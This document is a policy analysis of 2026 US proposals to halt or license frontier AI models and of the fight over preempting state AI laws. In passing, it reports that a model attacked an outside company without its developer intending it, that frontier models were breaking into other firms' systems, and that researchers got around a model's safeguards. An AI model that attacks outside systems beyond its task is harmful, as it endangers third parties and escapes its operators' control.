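On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and require access to models 45 days before release. Cruz blocked passage by objecting, and Warner promised to keep trying, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

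Warner's earlier bill, the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, would give the government early access to frontier models but no power to block their release. At least 21 days before release, a company would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) its model, including the weights. The NSA would test it and offer guidance, which the company could ignore. A company that skipped this step would face fines of at least $100,000 a day, and could stop the fines only by withdrawing the model and handing it over. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, describes this arrangement as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The bill defines frontier models by what they can do, so it would cover a dangerous model that took little computing to train, though only testing could show which models those are.

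### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's bill is the most sweeping. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported its launch on 23 September. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Developing or deploying superintelligence would stay illegal after that. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

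The summary defines superintelligence much more broadly than the word suggests, including systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. When Sanders announced the plan on 3 September, he described a mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Existing models might already meet the summary's definition. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra, which the company released on the day of Sanders's announcement, could count as artificial general intelligence. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so the sponsors would need to decide whether that includes products already on sale.

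Representative Ro Khanna, Democrat of California, proposed a plan that falls between this bill and the others. Semafor reported that the five-step plan called for a new federal agency and certification of new models. Certification would amount to a license if a company could not release a model without it.

### What the executive did without a new law

While Congress debated, the Trump administration was already influencing which models companies could offer. On 2 June the president signed an order asking developers to let the government measure their models' "advanced cyber capabilities". Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release, according to *AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the order also set up a clearinghouse where companies could volunteer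 to work with the government on cybersecurity. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

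That describes the pressure on companies well, but a formal license would at least give them an application process and a decision they could appeal. The administration has used something closer to an improvised halt authority. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained that the oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

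On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, the president and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The accord may improve the companies' own checks, but it does not require them to stop a model when an auditor finds a serious problem.

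### The case for a standing power, and the objections

A standing halt power makes sense only if a model could do serious damage before courts or regulators could respond through ordinary channels. The case for one doesn't depend on the industry's warnings about the end of humanity, which House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump consider overstated. The Hugging Face hack showed that a model can attack an outside company without its developer intending it to, and a similar attack on a hospital or power grid could kill people. The hack is weaker evidence for the mass-casualty risks in the FRONTIER Act.

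Supporters also have to show that companies would not stop a dangerous model themselves. Johnson says they can "self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Sen. Bernie Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Johnson's own concern about China counts against self-policing. He fears that a country that slows down will lose its lead, and a company that slows down alone could likewise lose its lead to competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June that the government be able to block unsafe models before deployment, according to Leodex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models*. That would bind his rivals too, although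 critics of licensing would suspect a large company of wanting rules that smaller ones cannot afford.

Trump's main objection is that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over these companies. The Anthropic episode partly supports him, since the administration did get two models withdrawn. But existing law does not reliably give the government the power to stop a model in the United States. The administration used a law about foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using both models, including any who wanted to hack American companies. Criminal charges, meanwhile, usually come after the harm. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that the episode shows the need for a transparent and legally sound way to handle such risks.

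Even with clear authority, officials would have to judge correctly when to use it. Anthropic disputed that the technique the researchers had found was dangerous, and said that rival models could do the same. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* observed that there was no neutral way to settle the matter. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* would have the Commerce Department's AI testing center decide on each release. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would eventually let private auditors do much of the checking, provided the government could always step in. Either approach would produce better evidence than officials had in June. The kill switch bill includes no testing program, so the Secretary would depend on the department's own investigations and on incident reports, which companies would have 15 days to file.

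The objection about China is stronger against some bills than others. "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", Johnson said, because the United States would lose its edge. That is a serious argument against the Sanders–Casar pause, which has no fixed end and would bind American developers before any treaty bound Chinese ones. The sponsors would rely on diplomacy and export controls to slow developers elsewhere. A 90-day order against one model would set the United States back much less, but it would still do some harm. Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 were catching up quickly by summer, and customers who lost an American model could switch to a Chinese one whose published weights American officials could not recall.

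Warner says the country can strengthen AI safety without losing the race, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the kill switch bill, goes further and argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers their competitors can't. That seems plausible for customers like banks and hospitals, but a reason for companies to have a switch doesn't show that the government should be able to use it.

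The risk of political misuse is harder to answer. A president could have a critic's model shut down or spare a supporter's, and could fire the officials who would sign the orders. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Cruz objected that Warner's bill gave an agency too much authority. The draft he was negotiating would contain a power to block models, so he can hardly oppose every such power, but that draft would at least let companies go to court.

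The kill switch bill offers little protection against misuse. Its orders have no expiry date and stay in force while the company petitions the Secretary. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition fails. The appeals court has no deadline, so a company could lose months of revenue and then win its case. The FRONTIER Act guards against misuse much better because its orders expire and the Secretary has to justify them. Trahan also prefers the Commerce Department because the public could see work there that would otherwise be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

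The FRONTIER Act would also be federal officials' only means of restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This restriction on officials could prevent a repeat of the June episode, but an administration might get around it by giving another reason, such as espionage. Even so, the danger of misuse seems a better argument for a narrow statute than for none, because the administration has already shown it will act without one. An expiry date and a deadline for the court would make the kill switch bill considerably safer.

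### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, when any of these bills that have not become law will lapse. The sponsors will be better placed to try again. Lieu is vice chair of the House Democratic caucus, and the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats are doing on AI. In the Senate, Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. She opposes a light-touch approach, so a new bill would probably require more government testing than the Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft.

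Trump can still veto any bill Democrats pass, and overriding the veto would take many Republican votes. Democrats could attach a halt power to a spending or defense bill that he wants to sign. He might also object less to a power for his own officials than to new duties for companies. In that case, limits on the power, such as expiry dates and court review, would be the hardest part for him to accept.

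## The push to suspend state AI laws, and its link to federal power

The word "moratorium" has two nearly opposite meanings in the debate over AI law. The Sanders–Casar bill would impose a moratorium on AI development, requiring companies to stop building advanced systems. The moratorium that Congress debated in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws and left companies free to keep building.

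A state-law moratorium is a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress often preempts state laws by writing a federal rule, but the 2025 proposal would have overridden state AI laws without replacing them with any federal safety rule.

### The ten-year ban of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a clause barring states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied the ban to federal broadband grants, so a state that enforced its AI laws would risk losing the money. The clause changed several times before the Senate voted, according to The Washington Times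 (2025).

Cruz's version let a state keep its AI laws if it was willing to lose grant money. Axios (2025) reported that some of his fellow Republican senators opposed this because they thought their states already had valuable AI laws and disliked the threat to popular grants.

Cruz then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to cut the ban to five years, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Andrews wrote in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the revised ban had momentum until Blackburn backed out. Cruz said the deal protected children and artists, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Blackburn told MeriTalk that the language could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On the evening of 30 June, she joined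 Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the ban.

Early on 1 July the Senate adopted the amendment 99–1, with only Thom Tillis, Republican of North Carolina, voting to keep the ban. The Senate then passed the rest of the package 51–50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on 4 July, as Inside Privacy reports.

The 99-1 vote overstates the opposition to preemption, because the compromise had already collapsed and Cruz voted to strike the ban too. Cruz claimed the deal would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck with it, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Even Cantwell, who had fought the ban, said removing it would let senators work together on a federal framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium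 from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The vote showed that senators would not suspend state laws on those terms, but it left open whether they would do so in exchange for a federal law.

Outside Congress, both Republicans and Democrats opposed the ban. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas called the vote a "monumental win for Republican Governors". Forty state attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress in May to drop the ban. AI companies were divided. OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI laws, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt and that Congress should require transparency from developers.

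Senator Josh Hawley voted to strike the ban on state AI laws and introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act three months later. Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor in 2026. Both senators wanted a stronger federal role in AI but were unwilling to give up state laws before that role existed.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that in November they were circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which members are reluctant to vote down, but the final bill left it out.

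Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force whose only job is to fight state AI laws in court. A state whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to federal broadband money left over after paying for new networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the order and the disputes that followed.

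The order cannot cancel a state law. Under the Constitution, federal statutes override conflicting state laws, but an executive order only instructs the executive branch. The task force can sue, but it must persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. That is difficult while Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI. Agencies can withhold grants, but only on conditions that Congress has authorized. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote within days of the order that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

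The administration has also tried to use existing statutes to preempt state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Congress can give an agency that power, so the dispute is about whether it has done so here. A policy statement would not bind a court on that question.

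A lawsuit can still influence a state without a ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before any court had decided. How much the suits contributed is unclear, because Polis already had reservations when he signed the original act in 2024. The order also reaches well beyond frontier safety, since Colorado's original act mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending.

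### Does the argument for preemption work?

Supporters of suspending state AI laws argue first that differing rules burden companies. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, Republican of Indiana, warning that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. The burden is real, but state laws can differ without conflicting. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident and New York will give them 72 hours, so a company that always reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who can afford the extra paperwork. Differing rules would do more harm if one state required what another prohibited, or if they applied to small companies.

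The next premise is that AI is a national market. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for the whole country. Texans would then live under rules made by California legislators they cannot vote out. This seems the better reason for preemption, and it would hold even if compliance were free.

Supporters conclude from these premises that Congress should suspend state AI laws. That follows if Congress is ready to set a federal rule, which would address both the cost and the lack of a national vote. It doesn't follow if nothing replaces the state laws, because the premises only support replacing fifty rules with one.

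Blackburn said that Congress "can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until it passes protections of its own. A supporter of the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws could argue that general laws against fraud and negligence would remain, and that a pause would give Congress time to write something better. But those general laws usually apply after the harm is done, and companies already free of state rules would have less reason to help pass a federal one.

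The House version's ten-year ban was also far too long for this technology. California, New York and Illinois all enacted their frontier AI laws after the Senate vote, and the ban would have made all three unenforceable until 2035. By the summer of 2026, frontier models were breaking into outside companies' systems.

### Preemption as the price of a federal law

The executive order could not override state laws by itself, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress, and in the Senate they would usually need Democratic votes. Democrats had little reason to give up state protections without getting something in return. One possible deal would give companies a single national standard and give safety advocates binding federal duties on those companies. The Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft offers this kind of exchange, but of the two proposals, only the Obernolte–Trahan bill has a published text.

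On 20 March 2026, the White House publicly asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. It would also have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements.

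Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) observed that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general would have kept a role in enforcing the federal version, but state legislatures could not have strengthened it during the three-year preemption. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called this a "generational mistake". ARI had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

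In July the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. One cosponsor, Democrat Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called it "not perfect" but said Congress needed a bill that could pass and be signed into law. The new version dropped the three-year limit, so its override of state laws would last until Congress repealed it. But the override would cover only disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting.

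### What developers would owe, and who could stop a model

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act gives developers more duties as they grow:

- **Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations** would publish a report on each new model by the time it is deployed, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They would hire an independent auditor every year and normally report on risks from internal use every three months.
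- **Very large developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a federally licensed verification organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

A large developer could not build, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This is registration rather than licensing, because the department cannot reject a complete statement on safety grounds. The Act does license the verifiers, but a verifier that finds a model's safeguards inadequate cannot block the model's release. If the verifier thinks catastrophe is imminent, it must refer the model within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could use the Act's emergency power to halt it.

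In every other case the developer decides whether to release. The Act treats safeguards as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects that companies eager to release would do this weighing themselves. The verifiers would provide a partial check by reporting to the government at least every six months. But a developer could release a model between reports, and a finding that the risk is serious but not imminent would not stop the developer.

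The override would also rule out a state license for frontier models, because it would bar states from requiring a developer to obtain certification or "other approval" before releasing a model, where the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. A state law letting a governor shut down a dangerous model seems to fall outside the three subjects, so the Act might not expressly prohibit it. A company would probably argue in court that such a law conflicts with the federal emergency power, and the sponsors could avoid that lawsuit by settling the question in the text.

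### What the override could displace

Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the override targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the first two laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) covers the third.

| State law | One duty it imposes | Nearest duty in the FRONTIER Act |
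|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework | Publish one within a year of enactment |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The same deadline, through a channel the department has 180 days to create |
| Illinois SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | Undergo annual independent audits, starting within a year of enactment |

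On these duties the federal bill is about as demanding as the state laws, and its 72-hour deadline is much stricter than California's. The more serious problem is that the override of state laws has no start date, so it would apply on enactment, while most of the federal duties would begin months later. The verifier requirement would take longest to start, because the department would have to write rules and license the first verifier, and very large developers would then have up to a year to hire one. Congress could close the gap by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement takes effect.

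The Act's wording is also unclear. It bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a state could argue that a law already in force is not new, although the sponsors' stated aim suggests otherwise. ARI warns that courts might apply the override to ordinary safety laws for patients and consumers. The incident-reporting clause gives good reason for this concern, because it covers any "material failure of a safety mitigation" in an AI model, even one that could not cause a catastrophe. A state law requiring developers of medical AI to report such failures could be at risk.

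### Floor or ceiling

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling stops them from adding requirements. The FRONTIER Act would be a ceiling on the three subjects it covers. In a letter dated 16 September 2026, ARI and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for binding federal standards, a "strong floor" and compulsory independent audits. They said Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, also signed.

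The best argument for a floor is that federal law is slow to change. If a new danger appeared in 2028, a state could respond within months, whereas Congress has spent three years on frontier AI without passing a law. But a floor would give companies only part of what they want, because they would still have to comply with every stricter state law. A ceiling is easier to justify if the federal standard is strong and officials can update it quickly. The FRONTIER Act only partly meets that test, because officials could revise the minimum content of safety plans but could not lower the computing threshold to cover more models.

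*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September the full House had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer. The FRONTIER Act was still pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. After Democrats won the House, Trahan proposed on 19 November to turn the override into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive.

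Someone would have to decide which laws count as more protective. For example, a state might give developers longer to report incidents than Congress does but apply the duty to many more companies. A court could reasonably find that law more or less protective than the federal one. It would be simpler to let states add any duty that a company can meet while also obeying federal law.

A floor would also make the president less likely to sign. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. On AI, the administration has mainly sought to have Congress override state laws, and a floor would override much less state law. Democrats may therefore have to accept a ceiling on some subjects, and they would have good reason to ask for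 stronger federal powers in return.
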